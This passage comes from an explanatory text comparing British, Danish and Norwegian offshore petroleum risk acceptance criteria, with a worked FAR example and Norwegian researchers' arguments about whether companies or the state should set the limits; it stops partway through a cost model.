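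Norwegian law requires operators to have risk limits and meet them, but leaves most of the numbers to the operators. In Britain the regulator chose the numbers, but the law does not require companies to meet them as such. Their main duty is to reduce risk to a level as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). According to Vinnem, a British company must record the measures it considered, whether accepted or rejected, and a plan for implementation, while Norwegian rules require much less documentation. Norway is stricter about some equipment. For example, it requires free-fall lifeboats on every installation covered by its petroleum rules, and operators cannot use a risk analysis to avoid this requirement.

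Norway's lack of a broadly acceptable region makes only a limited difference in practice. HSE does not usually press for further reduction once a risk is below one in a million, but the legal duty to take reasonably practicable measures continues. According to Risktec, a risk consultancy, the risk at industrial facilities is rarely that low and tends to lie in the middle region.

### Objections to the British framework

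One objection is that the limit for workers is too lax. Risktec calls one in 1,000 "actually quite high" and compares it with the risk of making 116 hang-gliding flights or 200 scuba dives in a year. Companies seem to agree, since even with a published limit they often set their own stricter design targets of between one and three in 10,000 for new facilities.

HSE answers that the upper limit marks only the worst risk that could be tolerable, and that applying ALARP should bring the risk well below it. That is reasonable if inspectors enforce ALARP effectively. Otherwise, a limit of one in 1,000 will do little to restrain companies, because a company could let the risk to its workers rise several times over before reaching it.

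Companies can also misuse the published numbers. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, a 2018 paper by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticised how industry uses the HSE document. One common error is to compare the risk from a single accident scenario with a limit meant for a person's total risk. If a worker faces 20 scenarios, each with a one in 10,000 yearly chance of killing that worker, the total risk is about two in 1,000 a year. That is twice the limit, although each scenario alone is only a tenth of it.

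HSE could reply that it never wrote *Reducing risks, protecting people* as a manual for companies. In the preface, HSE explains that the document describes how it makes its own decisions, and that companies that want to copy the approach should allow for the difference in context. HSE still writes on the document's web page that it would not expect the average company to look at this material. This reply is less convincing for offshore operators, because HSE told its inspectors in the withdrawn note that companies submitting a safety case needed at least to address the document's arguments. Companies that know how HSE will judge their safety cases have good reason to use its numbers.

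Fløttum, a safety adviser at the Norwegian consultancy Safetec, warns that without an absolute limit, "everything" is open to discussion, safety may vary between installations, and companies may pay more attention to the process than to the result. HSE's insistence on good practice partly addresses these concerns, because a company cannot justify doing less than an established standard requires. It helps less with new technology, for which no standard exists yet.

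A stricter limit would not remove the need for judgement. HSE acknowledges that estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so a calculated risk of one in 3,000 could actually be one in 300, which is above the limit. HSE therefore asks for cautious estimates. Where the uncertainty is large, or the worst accident could kill many people, it expects companies to take measures that look reasonable at first sight, without waiting for a precise calculation.

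### Denmark's middle course

The Danish Working Environment Authority's *The ALARP principle in connection with offshore oil and gas operations* (2017) requires companies to set their own acceptance criteria for major accidents, but these may not be laxer than the highest acceptable risk in Danish offshore safety law or in recognised standards. The authority also expects them to be no laxer than the limits for comparable circumstances in the other North Sea countries. If the risk exceeds the company's limit, the company must stop the activity until it has reduced the risk.

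A Danish company therefore sets its own limit, as in Norway, but the authority can compare that limit with practice outside the company. If operators of similar platforms elsewhere in the North Sea used a FAR limit of 10, an operator that proposed 30 would have to explain why.

As in Britain, a company in Denmark must document the measures it has taken and those it has rejected, with the costs of the rejected measures and the reasons for rejecting them. It must also list the people who took part in the assessment and show that they were competent. The Danish authority has no fixed figure for gross disproportion and tells companies to find out what others have accepted in similar situations. Denmark is more lenient on low risks than either of its neighbours, because it has a "generally acceptable" level at which a company no longer needs to reduce the risk.

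The legal maximums that the Danish authority cites as examples concern noise, vibration and chemicals, so for major accidents the comparison with other countries probably depends largely on practice elsewhere in the North Sea. That comparison would stop a single company from choosing an unusually lax limit. It would do little if companies throughout the region kept the same limit for decades while their platforms became safer, because a Danish operator could then cite that limit as normal practice.

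## The Norwegian rules since 2002 and how a company applies them

Norway kept its 1991 rule when it combined its petroleum safety requirements into a joint set of regulations, which took effect in 2002. The current version dates from 2010 and also covers some onshore plants. Its Framework Regulations contain the general duties, its Management Regulations cover how companies analyse and control risk, and its Facilities Regulations cover design.

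Most provisions are goal-based. According to Havtil's *Safety and responsibility* (2024), a guide to the regime, the guidelines to the regulations often recommend an industry standard, and a company that follows the standard can regard the requirement as met. A company that chooses another solution must document that it works at least as well.

### The duty to set criteria

The text of Havtil's *The management regulations* (2010) lists amendments in almost every year since 2012, but Section 9, on acceptance criteria, last changed in January 2018. It requires the operator, and the company responsible for a mobile facility such as a drilling rig, to set criteria for four kinds of harm:

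- harm to the personnel on the facility as a whole, and to groups at particular risk
- loss of main safety functions, for offshore activities
- acute pollution from the facility
- damage to third parties, such as the neighbours of an onshore plant

The company must then use the criteria when it assesses the results of its risk analyses. Section 9 contains no numbers and does not prescribe a measure of risk, so a company can express its limit for personnel as a FAR, as an individual risk or in words. In the guideline, Havtil asks only that the criteria suit the analyses and help the company make decisions. Operators with facilities in the same area should cooperate so that their criteria are comparable in form, partly because they may need to plan for emergencies together. Havtil does not ask them in the guideline to choose the same level.

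Havtil describes a criterion as "an upper limit for what is considered an acceptable risk level", without specifying who must consider it acceptable. In practice the company decides, since Section 9 gives it the task of setting the criteria. The 1991 regulation required operators to set their criteria before the analysis, but Section 9 does not specify when they must do so. Another section of the Management Regulations requires decision criteria to be available before the company makes the decision, so it could set them after seeing the results of the analysis.

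Rig owners and operators both have to set criteria because a rig's design largely determines how low a crew can later keep the risk. If an operator with a FAR limit of 6 hires a rig designed for a FAR of 10, better procedures alone may not be enough to meet the limit.

Havtil and the Norwegian Environment Agency share the supervision of pollution. Havtil deals with the risk that a spill occurs, and the Environment Agency with the harm it would do to the environment. A company's criteria must cover both the risk and the harm.

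A company cannot use a risk calculation to set aside a specific legal requirement. If the rules demand a certain class of fire wall, the company must build it, even if the analysis gives a FAR of 4.0 with the wall and 4.1 without it.

### How the law enforces a limit the company chose

The Framework Regulations make these limits binding. Havtil's *§ 11 Risk reduction principles* requires companies to prevent harm in accordance with the legislation, including their own internal requirements and acceptance criteria where these matter for complying with it. Under the guideline, companies must meet the criteria regardless of cost. An operator that has chosen a FAR limit of 10 must therefore meet it as if the state had set it.

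If the operator exceeds its limit, it must treat this as a nonconformity. Under the Management Regulations, it must record and correct the nonconformity, find the cause and take measures to prevent it from happening again. Until then, it must take compensating measures to keep operations prudent.

A company that chooses a FAR limit of 5 takes on a stricter legal duty than one that chooses 10, but it gets no legal advantage. Companies therefore have a reason to choose limits they are sure they can meet.

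Once a company has met its limits, it must still reduce risk further. It must choose the technical, operational or organisational solutions that give the best results, judged individually and together, unless the costs are significantly disproportionate to the risk reduction. Havtil describes this as reducing risk where possible "without unreasonable cost or drawback", but gives no figure for how disproportionate the costs must be. It enforces the test differently for activities that could cause a major accident than for small, lower-risk construction jobs.

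The company must also replace hazardous factors with ones that are less hazardous overall. Havtil's *§ 4 Risk reduction* requires both barriers and solutions that make accidents less likely. It gives measures that protect everyone priority over those that protect one person at a time, so a fire wall would normally come before breathing masks. Havtil's *§ 5 Design of facilities* requires that the major accident risk be "as low as possible" and that no single mistake or component failure have unacceptable consequences. The *Alexander L. Kielland*, which capsized after one brace broke, would have failed this last requirement.

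### Risk as consequences with uncertainty

The guideline to the Framework Regulations defines risk as the consequences of the activities, with associated uncertainty. According to *Does the 2024 version of the NORSOK Z-013 standard bridge the gap* (Lorentzen-Styr, Bjørnsen and Røyksund, 2025), the regulator replaced a probability-based definition with this one in 2015 because it wanted companies to pay more attention to uncertainties and possible surprises that are hard to capture in a purely probabilistic analysis.

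The definition fits poorly with a numerical limit because it counts uncertainty as part of the risk, and a comparison with the limit leaves uncertainty out. Suppose two platforms each have a calculated FAR of 4, but one calculation uses decades of relevant leak data and the other uses rough guesses about new equipment. Both platforms pass a limit of 10 by the same margin, even though the second number is much more uncertain. The Management Regulations partly make up for this by requiring companies to assess sensitivity and uncertainty in their risk analyses.

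### The state's own limit

The state has kept the 1981 guideline's 10⁻⁴ criterion for the loss of main safety functions and made it a binding design rule in Havtil's *§ 11 Loads, load effects and resistance*, part of the Facilities Regulations. When engineers determine the loads from fires and explosions, they may not count on fire water to reduce them. A designer therefore may not make a steel column weaker on the grounds that a sprinkler system would cool it.

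Havtil's *§ 7 Main safety functions* specifies how long each function must last. The load-bearing structure, the safe areas and the rooms from which the crew fights the accident must last until everyone has left the facility. The escape routes, and the protection that stops the accident from spreading, must last until people have left the areas outside the fire. Both periods include the time needed for search and rescue. The 1981 guideline normally required an escape route from central areas to stay usable for an hour. Under today's rule, the required time depends on how long the evacuation takes.

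The regulation does not specify how analysts should group loads before comparing them with the limit, although the grouping can decide whether a design passes. Suppose fires with a combined yearly probability of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ could block the only escape route from an area. The design fails if the analyst treats them as one load, but passes if the analyst divides them into large and small fires with a probability of 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ each, because both are then below the limit. The 1981 guideline avoided this problem by adding up all the excluded events of the same type. Today Havtil refers companies to an annex of the industry standard NORSOK Z-013 for a fuller description of the criterion.

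The table shows how the rules divide the decisions.

| Matter | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Limit for personnel and for exposed groups | The company |
| Limit for loss of main safety functions | The state, at 10⁻⁴ per year; the company also sets its own, which may be stricter |
| Limit for acute pollution | The company |
| Limit for damage to third parties | The company |
| Cost test for further risk reduction | The state words the test; the company applies it |
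| Method of risk analysis | The company, which can follow the industry standard or choose another suitable method |

### The industry standard

The Norwegian petroleum industry has developed the NORSOK standards since 1994. Experts from employers' organisations, unions and government write them. NORSOK Z-013 covers risk analysis and emergency preparedness analysis, and Havtil's *Guidelines regarding the management regulations* (2024) list it among the standards that companies should use to meet the requirements for both kinds of analysis.

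The word "should" leaves companies a choice. Writing for the regulator, Heide (2024) explained in *Revidert NORSOK Z-013 Risiko- og beredskapsvurdering* ("Revised NORSOK Z-013 risk and preparedness assessment") that the regulations do not require Z-013 but do require at least the level of safety it provides. Heide also asked companies not to search the standard for loopholes that would let them accept poorer solutions. In 2020, before the revision, the regulator wanted the new edition to stop companies from "analysing themselves away from" the loads that a platform must withstand.

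The current edition, Standard Norge's *NORSOK Z-013:2024* (2024), replaced one from 2010. Its scope expressly excludes setting risk acceptance criteria and deciding whether to accept or reduce a risk. A company can learn from the standard how to calculate the expected number of deaths in a gas explosion, but not how many are too many. The regulations contain no number for deaths either, so a company that wants a precedent for its limit has to look to its own past practice, its licence partners or other operators.

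The standard contains binding methods for companies that choose to follow it. *NORSOK Z-013:2024*, Sandøy's (2024) presentation of the new edition, describes an updated method for calculating the loss of main safety functions. Analysts now apply it to each fire area instead of to the larger main areas of the platform. The standard also defines how large a load must be to count as destroying a function. Other annexes contain methods for calculating leaks and deaths. Two analysts who study the same platform should therefore get more similar results than before.

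The new edition also gives companies considerable freedom over how much to calculate. Sandøy contrasts two approaches:

- A company can use full probabilistic methods, describe the risk in numbers and update the numbers regularly during operation.
- It can use simplified methods, describe the risk in words, and then concentrate on following up barriers and assumptions.

The simplified methods build on experience with familiar designs. As Lorentzen-Styr and colleagues explain, a project team might conclude that the explosion risk on a new platform is at least as low as on similar platforms in operation, and then use a ready-made method to determine the explosion loads. The standard limits the use of such methods to conditions in which they are valid. For explosion loads, these include natural ventilation, a maximum size for the area and a certain openness at its edges. The company must also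 check whether anything about the design or location makes a hazard unusual. This approach avoids the delays of full risk analyses, whose results can arrive after the designers have made their decisions.

A company that describes its risk only in words has no FAR to compare with a numerical limit. It would need either a separate calculation or a qualitative criterion, such as a requirement that the new platform be no riskier than established ones. Section 9 allows such a criterion, but it depends on which platforms the company picks for comparison. Lorentzen-Styr and colleagues knew of very little scientific guidance on how to make such comparisons.

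They also find that the new edition puts less emphasis on risk acceptance criteria than the old one. According to Sandøy's summary, companies should not evaluate risk only by comparing it with the criteria. They must also assess whether the risk is ALARP and document the measures they considered and how they evaluated them. In 2021, Vinnem described British rules as requiring much more documentation of such decisions than Norwegian rules. The new edition reduces that difference for companies that follow the standard.

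Lorentzen-Styr and colleagues identify a weakness that also affects the state's limit. The standard allows a probability to express variation, uncertainty or belief. Although the methods for calculating probabilities have become more uniform, the standard gives no guidance on which of these a particular result means. One analyst could understand a probability of 10⁻⁴ as the share of similar platforms that would lose an escape route in a year, and another as a degree of belief about the platform being analysed.

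In December 2024, the reference list in Havtil's guidelines still cited the 2010 edition of Z-013. In its proposed rule changes, Havtil (2026) kept Z-013 as a recommended standard and suggested that risk analyses also identify the measures needed against digital failures and attacks.

### What the regulator checks

Havtil becomes involved at several points before a platform produces oil. The company needs an approved plan for development and operation (PDO), which Havtil assesses as part of its supervision. The assessment is a good time to question a criterion, since a later objection can be as expensive as the one to Statfjord B and C.

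The operator also needs Havtil's consent at certain milestones, including exploration drilling, putting a facility into service, making major modifications that the approved plan does not cover, and using the facility beyond its planned lifetime. Havtil normally takes nine weeks to process an application. It describes a consent as a formal expression of its confidence that the company can carry out the activity prudently and within the regulations. In principle, a consent does not expire, but the company must make sure that the conditions behind it continue to hold. If they change significantly, Havtil can require a new application.

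An application to extend a facility's life must contain additional information, which should cover known weaknesses, necessary repairs, the effects of ageing and how long the facility can remain in use. The company submits the application one year before the planned lifetime ends. For an old fixed platform, the company may still follow older technical requirements in several areas, except where it substantially rebuilds the platform. Havtil points out that the rest of today's safety regulations apply in full. The duty to set acceptance criteria therefore covers old platforms as well as new ones.

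None of these steps amounts to approval of the company's criteria. According to Havtil's guide, nothing in the regime implies that Havtil approves "facilities, equipment, components, procedures, qualifications or the like". Havtil's reason is that approval would transfer responsibility from the company to the government, which is the old argument for internal control. The list does not mention acceptance criteria, but the same reason applies to them, and Section 9 contains no approval step.

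Havtil can still act against a company that neglects its criteria, such as one that has set no limit for an exposed group or has ignored a result above its limit. A limit that seems too high is harder to challenge. Because the rules give no number, Havtil would presumably have to argue that the limit is incompatible with the general duty to operate prudently.

After start-up, Havtil supervises mostly through audits. It usually announces them in advance, meets managers and employee representatives, and checks a sample of conditions. Heide put the regulator's staff at about 180 in 2024, and these staff also supervise other activities, including offshore wind and carbon storage. Havtil audits where it considers the risk highest.

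When an audit finds a breach, the company must explain how it will correct the breach. For serious breaches, Havtil can issue a legally binding order and impose a coercive fine if the company does not comply. If there is acute danger, it can stop the activity at once. Havtil publishes its audit reports, orders and consents. Other documents are open to the public on request unless an exemption applies, and Havtil wholly or partly refuses only about 3% of requests. But Section 9 does not require companies to publish their criteria, so an outsider may have to look for them in documents that Havtil holds.

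As a second check, the other companies in a licence must see to it that the operator meets its obligations and must act if they discover a breach. *Recommended guidelines for managing major accident risk in licences* (2015), from the industry association Offshore Norge, recommends that operators give partners access to their risk analyses and internal documents that matter for major accident risk. Partners should receive the operator's assessment when they decide on a design concept, a plan for development and operation (PDO) or an application for consent. They should also hold working meetings on major accidents, regularly for fields in production and before exploration drilling or removal.

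Partners have experience from other fields and can recognise an unusually lax limit, but they are less independent than a regulator because they pay part of the cost of any safety measure. Employees have no such financial stake, and they have the strongest reason to ask why the company chose its limit because they are the ones who would die in an accident. The law requires companies to involve them in decisions about safety.

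### A worked example

Suppose an operator is designing a platform that will always have 100 people on board. It sets upper limits of FAR 10 for the crew as a whole, one of the example values Haugen and Rausand list, and FAR 15 for any particularly exposed group.

The operator can convert a FAR as follows:

expected deaths per year = FAR × people on board × 8,760 ÷ 10⁸

individual risk per year = FAR × a worker's hours on board per year ÷ 10⁸

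At the limit, this gives about 0.088 expected deaths a year and an individual risk of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ for a worker who spends a third of the year on board. These figures are consistent, because the platform needs 300 workers if everyone works a third of the year, and 300 times the individual risk is about 0.088.

The analysis then gives a FAR of 4.

| | At the limit (FAR 10) | Calculated (FAR 4) |
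|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 0.088 | 0.035 |
| Average time per expected death | 11 years | 29 years |
| Individual risk per year | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The crew as a whole is well within the limit. But an expected 0.035 deaths a year could come from occasional accidents that each kill one person, or from a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that kills 35. The FAR is the same in both cases. The operator therefore has to examine the accident sequences behind the number, as the Management Regulations require.

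The operator also has to check the risk to each exposed group. Suppose ten of the 100 people on board work in the process area and have a FAR of 13, and the other 90 have a FAR of 3. The average is (10 × 13 + 90 × 3) ÷ 100 = 4, and the process workers are within their limit of 15. If the process workers had a FAR of 22 and the others a FAR of 2, the average would still be 4, but the operator would have to reduce the risk to the process workers whatever it cost.

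The operator then checks the main safety functions. If a fire with a yearly probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ would block the only escape route from the drilling area, the design breaks the state's rule, even though its FAR is low. The operator must protect the route, provide another or make the fire less likely. It must also check the design against its criteria for pollution and third parties and comply with every specific technical requirement.

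If the design passes all these checks, the operator still has to look for ways to reduce the risk further. Suppose its engineers propose welding pipe joints that the design would otherwise bolt together, which removes places where gas could leak. The change costs 15 million kroner and lowers the FAR from 4 to 3.6. Over 25 years, it prevents

0.4 × 100 × 8,760 ÷ 10⁸ × 25 ≈ 0.088 expected deaths

at a cost of about 171 million kroner per death prevented.

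Haugen and Rausand report a range of 20 to 100 million kroner for the value of preventing a death. The welding costs 1.7 times the highest value and between eight and nine times the lowest. An operator that uses the highest value would find it hard to call the cost significantly disproportionate, while one that uses the lowest could reasonably argue for rejecting the measure. The regulations do not specify which value or factor is right. The operator should also count the leaks, damage and lost production that the welding would prevent, because the duty to reduce risk covers the environment and material assets as well as people.

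The operator must then consider how far it can trust the figure of 4. The 2024 edition of Z-013 includes a method for judging how critical each assumption is. According to Lorentzen-Styr and colleagues, the analysts consider how strongly the result depends on the assumption, how likely the assumption is to be wrong, and how good the knowledge behind it is.

In this example, the analysis assumes that only ten people at a time work in the process area. If a maintenance campaign raised the number to 30 and left 70 people elsewhere, the FAR would rise to (30 × 13 + 70 × 3) ÷ 100 = 6. The platform would still be within its limit, but the risk would be 50% higher than the analysis showed. The operator must state such assumptions so that it can follow them up, and must decide in advance which changes will require a new analysis. If the uncertainty instead concerned a new type of valve with little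 operating history, the precautionary rule would favour a well-tested valve.

These duties continue throughout the platform's life. The operator must monitor indicators of major accident risk, learn from incidents on its own and other companies' facilities, and keep looking for improvements. It must also set safety objectives, which Havtil expects it to raise as it achieves them. Neither Section 9 nor its guideline applies this expectation to acceptance criteria, so the operator may leave its FAR limit at 10 even if the calculated FAR falls from 4 to 2.

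## The case made by Norwegian researchers, 1998 to 2012

A fixed risk limit stops affecting decisions once the calculated risk falls far below it. Between 1998 and 2012, a few Norwegian researchers explained why they expected such limits to have little effect. They first questioned what it means to accept a risk, then proposed managing risk without acceptance criteria, and finally argued that if Norway kept the criteria, the state should set them.

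Few researchers made this case. The risk researcher Terje Aven co-wrote three of the four main papers and the 2020 evaluation by Abrahamsen and colleagues. The evaluation sets out many of the arguments in more detail, but because Aven co-wrote it, it does not confirm them independently.

### Accepting a decision rather than a risk

Vatn's *A discussion of the acceptable risk problem* (1998) built on the claim in *Acceptable Risk*, a 1981 book by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, that no risk is acceptable unconditionally. People accept a decision that carries a risk because the decision also brings them some benefit, so whether they should accept it depends on the alternatives.

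Suppose an operator with a FAR limit of 10 is considering a design with a FAR of 8. If another design with a FAR of 3 costs only 5 million kroner more, few people would find the riskier design acceptable. If every safer design cost so much that nobody would develop the field, more people might accept the design with a FAR of 8. That design meets the limit in both cases, because 8 is less than 10.

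Vatn therefore treated acceptance criteria as constraints on a larger decision. The company looks for the set of actions that will

maximise E[u(X)], subject to pᵢ < pᵢᴬ for each undesired event i

Here X stands for outcomes such as deaths, injuries, lost production and costs. The utility function u expresses how good or bad the decision maker considers these outcomes, and E is the expected value. pᵢ is the probability of an undesired event, such as an accident that kills five or more people, and pᵢᴬ is the company's limit for that probability.

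To use this method, managers decide which outcomes matter and how much of one they would give up for another. Analysts then model how each safety measure would change the outcomes, and the company picks the best combination of measures that stays within the limits. Vatn thought the industry had concentrated too much on the limits and too little on the trade-offs. In Vatn's opinion, companies often set their criteria rather arbitrarily and would often do better to replace some of them with explicit trade-offs.

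Having many criteria can also lead a company away from the best overall solution. Abrahamsen and colleagues give the example of a system with ten subsystems and a required reliability of 0.90. If all ten must work, a simple way to meet the requirement is to demand 0.99 from each, because 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.90. But if nine almost never fail, the tenth needs a reliability of only about 0.90. The money spent raising it to 0.99 could have prevented more harm elsewhere.

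For deaths, Vatn cited Aven's advice to set limits only for individual risk and for the probability of an accident that kills several people. One example was a limit on individual risk of one in 1,000 per year, on the argument that most people face a risk of about that size, so it cannot be totally unacceptable. This argument fits poorly with Vatn's own starting point. People take everyday risks in return for the benefits of everyday life, which does not show that an employer may add an equal risk to save money on a platform.

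Vatn also held that analysts should average over the values they consider possible when comparing an uncertain probability with a limit. If they think 0.2 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ are equally likely, the average is 0.8 × 10⁻⁴, which meets a limit of 10⁻⁴. Vatn considered it irrelevant that a large share of the possible values might lie above the limit.

By 2020, Aven and his co-authors were giving this uncertainty much more weight. Abrahamsen and colleagues describe a method, published by Aven in 2013, that also considers the strength of knowledge. Under this method, if a result meets the limit by only a small or moderate margin and the knowledge behind it is not strong, the company must treat the risk as unacceptable and reduce it. The platform in the example would therefore fail under Aven's method, although it would pass under Vatn's rule. The critics of acceptance criteria thus disagreed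 about what a calculated risk means.

Vatn wanted to help managers make better decisions within the existing regulations. The proposal kept the criteria, and Vatn stressed that no trade-off could override them. The utility function would therefore contain management's preferences, which may differ from those of the workforce or the public. Vatn also acknowledged that companies had rarely used decision analysis successfully and that most people could not follow it. A worker can check whether 4 is less than 10 much more easily than a utility function with a dozen weights.

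In *Use of risk acceptance criteria in Norwegian offshore industry*, Hokstad, Vatn and colleagues (2004) reviewed why and how companies used the criteria and discussed principles for deciding when to accept a risk. They also examined how the acceptability of a risk relates to the costs and benefits of reducing it, mainly under ALARP. Aven, one of the co-authors, went further a year later.

### Managing risk without limits

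Many people in the Norwegian industry believed that a risk analysis was meaningless without acceptance criteria. Aven and Vinnem (2005), in *On the use of risk acceptance criteria*, rejected this and presented a regime without any. They wanted cost-effectiveness "in a wide sense" to guide decisions, which would bring Norwegian practice closer to British practice but not make it identical. ALARP already applied in Norway, but acceptance criteria played a more active part in Norwegian risk assessments than in British ones.

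Part of the case against predefined limits is that companies had to set them before the risk analysis, as both the 1991 regulation and the 2010 edition of the industry standard required. Abrahamsen and colleagues point out that nobody can choose a meaningful number for a new kind of activity before studying its risk. A company that has to choose one anyway will pick a lax limit to avoid accidentally ruling out a good solution.

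The researchers also consider what happens if the limit turns out to be too strict. For example, a company may plan a short but dangerous operation whose calculated risk is far above the company's limit. If managers believe the operation is necessary, they may look for ways to make it safer, but they may also be tempted to adjust the assumptions in the analysis, or the criterion itself, until the operation passes.

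If the limit is lax, the analysis mostly confirms what everyone already knows, but it can still use up the time and attention needed to look for improvements. Comparing the risk with a limit gives a definite answer, whereas an ALARP assessment has no obvious end because there may always be another measure to consider. A project team with a deadline therefore has good reason to finish the comparison first and treat the result as the conclusion.

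The way engineers learn about criteria may encourage this. In their teaching slides, Haugen and Rausand say that an acceptance criterion defines the level at which to stop reducing risk. In Norway, an engineer who stopped at the FAR limit would not meet the duty to reduce risk further.

However, the critics tend to overlook that setting the limit in advance makes it harder for an operator to fit the limit to its results without being noticed. An operator that waited for the results could respond to a calculated FAR of 12 by choosing a limit of 15. Aven and Vinnem's solution avoids this problem by dropping the number altogether, but others then have no fixed limit against which to judge the company's decision.

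Abrahamsen and colleagues summarise one way to judge a safety measure without comparing the platform's total risk with a limit:

1. If the measure improves safety and costs little, carry it out.
2. If the uncertainties are small enough for a meaningful cost-benefit analysis, carry out the measure if the analysis favours it.
3. Consider carrying out the measure if it reduces uncertainty or makes the platform more robust.

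Managers then weigh the results together with the weaknesses of the analysis. Where the uncertainty is large and an accident could be very severe, the third step matters most, and analysts should pay particular attention to the worst cases.

The earlier example of the welded pipe joints shows how much this leaves to judgement. The welding cost 15 million kroner, or about 171 million per death prevented. If the company counted only deaths and valued preventing one at 100 million kroner, welding would fail a cost-benefit analysis. But welding also removes places where gas could leak, so the company should still consider it. The company isn't required to weld the joints, however, so two companies could follow all three steps and reach different decisions.

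A regime without limits therefore relies heavily on the people who run it. Someone has to propose safety measures before anyone can assess them, and Abrahamsen and colleagues doubt that companies are always motivated enough to propose them, or that they do so early enough for changes to be cheap.

Cost-benefit analysis can also weaken ALARP. A company that rejects every measure that costs slightly more than its expected benefit is no longer applying the test of gross disproportion. Like a FAR, an expected value does not distinguish small accidents from disasters.

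Aven and Vinnem would presumably answer that this is why they wrote "in a wide sense". Cost-effectiveness need not mean a narrow calculation if the company also considers uncertainty, robustness and the possibility of a disaster. But a wider sense makes it harder for a regulator to show that a company has applied the test wrongly. The idea of dropping the requirement for criteria nevertheless survived in Havtil's *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria*, which includes a function-based regime as one of four approaches.

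### The ethical case for a fixed limit

The strongest reason to keep a limit comes from an example Vatn used against cost-benefit analysis. In it, an operator plans to scrap or sell an old platform within two years. A safety measure would protect people for only a short time, so it may not seem worth the money, even though the workers face the same daily danger as they would on a platform with many years left.

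The effect can be large. In a hypothetical example, a measure costs 10 million kroner and prevents 0.01 expected deaths a year. On a platform with 25 years left, it prevents 0.25 expected deaths, at 40 million kroner per death prevented. On a platform with two years left, it prevents 0.02, at 500 million kroner per death prevented. An operator that valued preventing a death at 100 million kroner would use the measure to protect workers on the first platform but not on the second.

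Vatn considered this unfair to the workers. He proposed counting deaths among the most exposed workers as a separate outcome and giving those deaths extra weight in the utility function. This would work if the managers chose a high enough weight, but they could also choose a low one or none. A limit on individual risk protects workers regardless of the managers' preferences or the platform's remaining life, but it helps only those whose risk would otherwise exceed it. If the workers on the old platform are already within the limit, the extra weight would help them more.

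Abrahamsen and colleagues connect minimum levels of safety with duty ethics, which judges an action by the principles behind it as well as by its results. In duty ethics, each life has a value of its own, whereas utilitarianism compares only the total consequences for everyone. They see ALARP as a mixture of the two, because it gives safety priority as a matter of principle, but costs can still be decisive in extreme cases.

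Duty ethics does not determine the number, however. Anyone choosing between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 will consider what each limit would cost and which activities it would rule out, so the decision still depends partly on consequences. Workers may also receive higher pay for accepting risk, which makes it less obvious what the company owes them.

There is an argument for a limit within cost-benefit analysis too. Economists often derive the value of preventing a death from what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. If someone would pay $2,000 to avoid a one in 1,000 chance of dying, the value is

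ΔW ÷ ΔP = $2,000 ÷ 0.001 = $2 million

where ΔW is the payment and ΔP the reduction in risk. Vatn cites work by Ronald Howard and colleagues from 1978, which put this value at $1 million to $4 million for risks of about one in 1,000. They also found it reasonable for a person facing an 80% chance of death to place an infinite value on survival. The price for small risks therefore cannot simply be applied to large ones. An upper limit on individual risk helps keep the analysis within the range where its prices make sense.

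These arguments support a limit on the risk to each person more strongly than a limit on a platform's average FAR. They also leave open who should set the limit. If a limit is meant to keep workers' safety from being traded off against profit, it is odd to let the company that makes the profit set it.

### Why a company would choose a weak limit

Abrahamsen and colleagues argue that a company that sets its own limit will rationally make it as weak as it can. An operator wants the best balance between safety, cost and production, and a strict limit can only take options away.

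A hypothetical operator can choose between three designs and has valued each after subtracting the accident costs it expects to bear.

| Design | Calculated FAR | Value to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10.0 billion kroner |
| B | 4 | 9.8 billion kroner |
| C | 2 | 9.0 billion kroner |

With a FAR limit of 10, the operator chooses A, just as it would without a limit. With a limit of 5, it has to choose B and loses 200 million kroner. With a limit of 3, it has to choose C and loses a billion. No limit can make the operator better off, because it could already have chosen B or C if it had wanted to. In general, if V is the value of the best design and V(R₀) the value of the best design that meets the limit R₀, then

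V(R₀) ≤ V

The two are equal only if the limit leaves at least one of the best designs available. An operator that does not yet know its preferred design's FAR has even more reason to leave a wide margin. If the FAR turns out to be 6 or 9, a limit of 10 still allows the design, while a limit of 7 might rule it out. The operator cannot easily correct a mistake later, because the law requires it to meet its limit whatever the cost.

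Analysts often handle uncertainty by making pessimistic assumptions, which raise the calculated risk. Operators then have to set a higher limit so that acceptable designs can pass. Abrahamsen and colleagues write that this practice helps to entrench weak criteria. They also ask whether an operator that kept tightening its limits would be running its business rationally.

A weak limit does not by itself make a platform more dangerous. The operator in the example would choose design A with or without the limit of 10. If A is also the best design for everyone else, the limit wastes effort but does no other harm. To show that weak limits leave people with too little protection, one also has to show that companies prefer too much risk, or that checking the limit displaces better safety work.

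The argument also assumes that a strict limit on one project brings the company as a whole no benefits of its own, which is not always true. Senior managers may want to control project managers, whose success depends on finishing on time and within budget. In a 2011 paper that Abrahamsen and colleagues quote, Jongejan, Jonkman, Aven and Ale argued that acceptance criteria can steer such people towards the decisions their superiors want and stop them from sacrificing safety to short-term interests. Criteria can also save a large organisation from evaluating every case separately.

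A strict limit might also reassure unions, licence partners or the regulator. British companies often set design targets several times stricter than the published limit for workers. But missing a design target need not have the same consequences as exceeding a legally binding limit. A Norwegian operator could get many of the benefits of a strict limit by announcing an ambitious target while keeping its official acceptance criterion weak.

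Abrahamsen and colleagues do not think Norwegian petroleum companies need risk acceptance criteria to make them take risk seriously, since risk management is already central to the industry. They suspect that weak criteria lead managers to stop paying attention to risk once a platform meets them, though theory alone cannot settle whether this happens in real projects.

### The losses a company does not bear

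In *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) used expected utility theory to explain why companies might prefer too much risk. In this theory, a decision maker weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. They concluded that criteria set by the industry would not, in general, serve society as a whole, and that if Norway used criteria at all, the authorities should set them.

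The reason is what economists call a negative externality, a cost that falls on other people and that the decision maker ignores. Abrahamsen and colleagues give the textbook example of a factory whose pollution harms its neighbours' health and makes other businesses less productive. An offshore accident can have similar effects. The operator may lose its platform, production and part of its reputation, but a large spill also harms fisheries and coastal communities, and no payment fully compensates for a death.

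A toy model with invented numbers shows how this affects the choice of risk. A company spends x dollars a year on safety. The yearly probability of a disaster is p, and the disaster would cause a loss of L dollars. The company minimises its total expected cost:

x + pL, where p = p₀e^(−kx)

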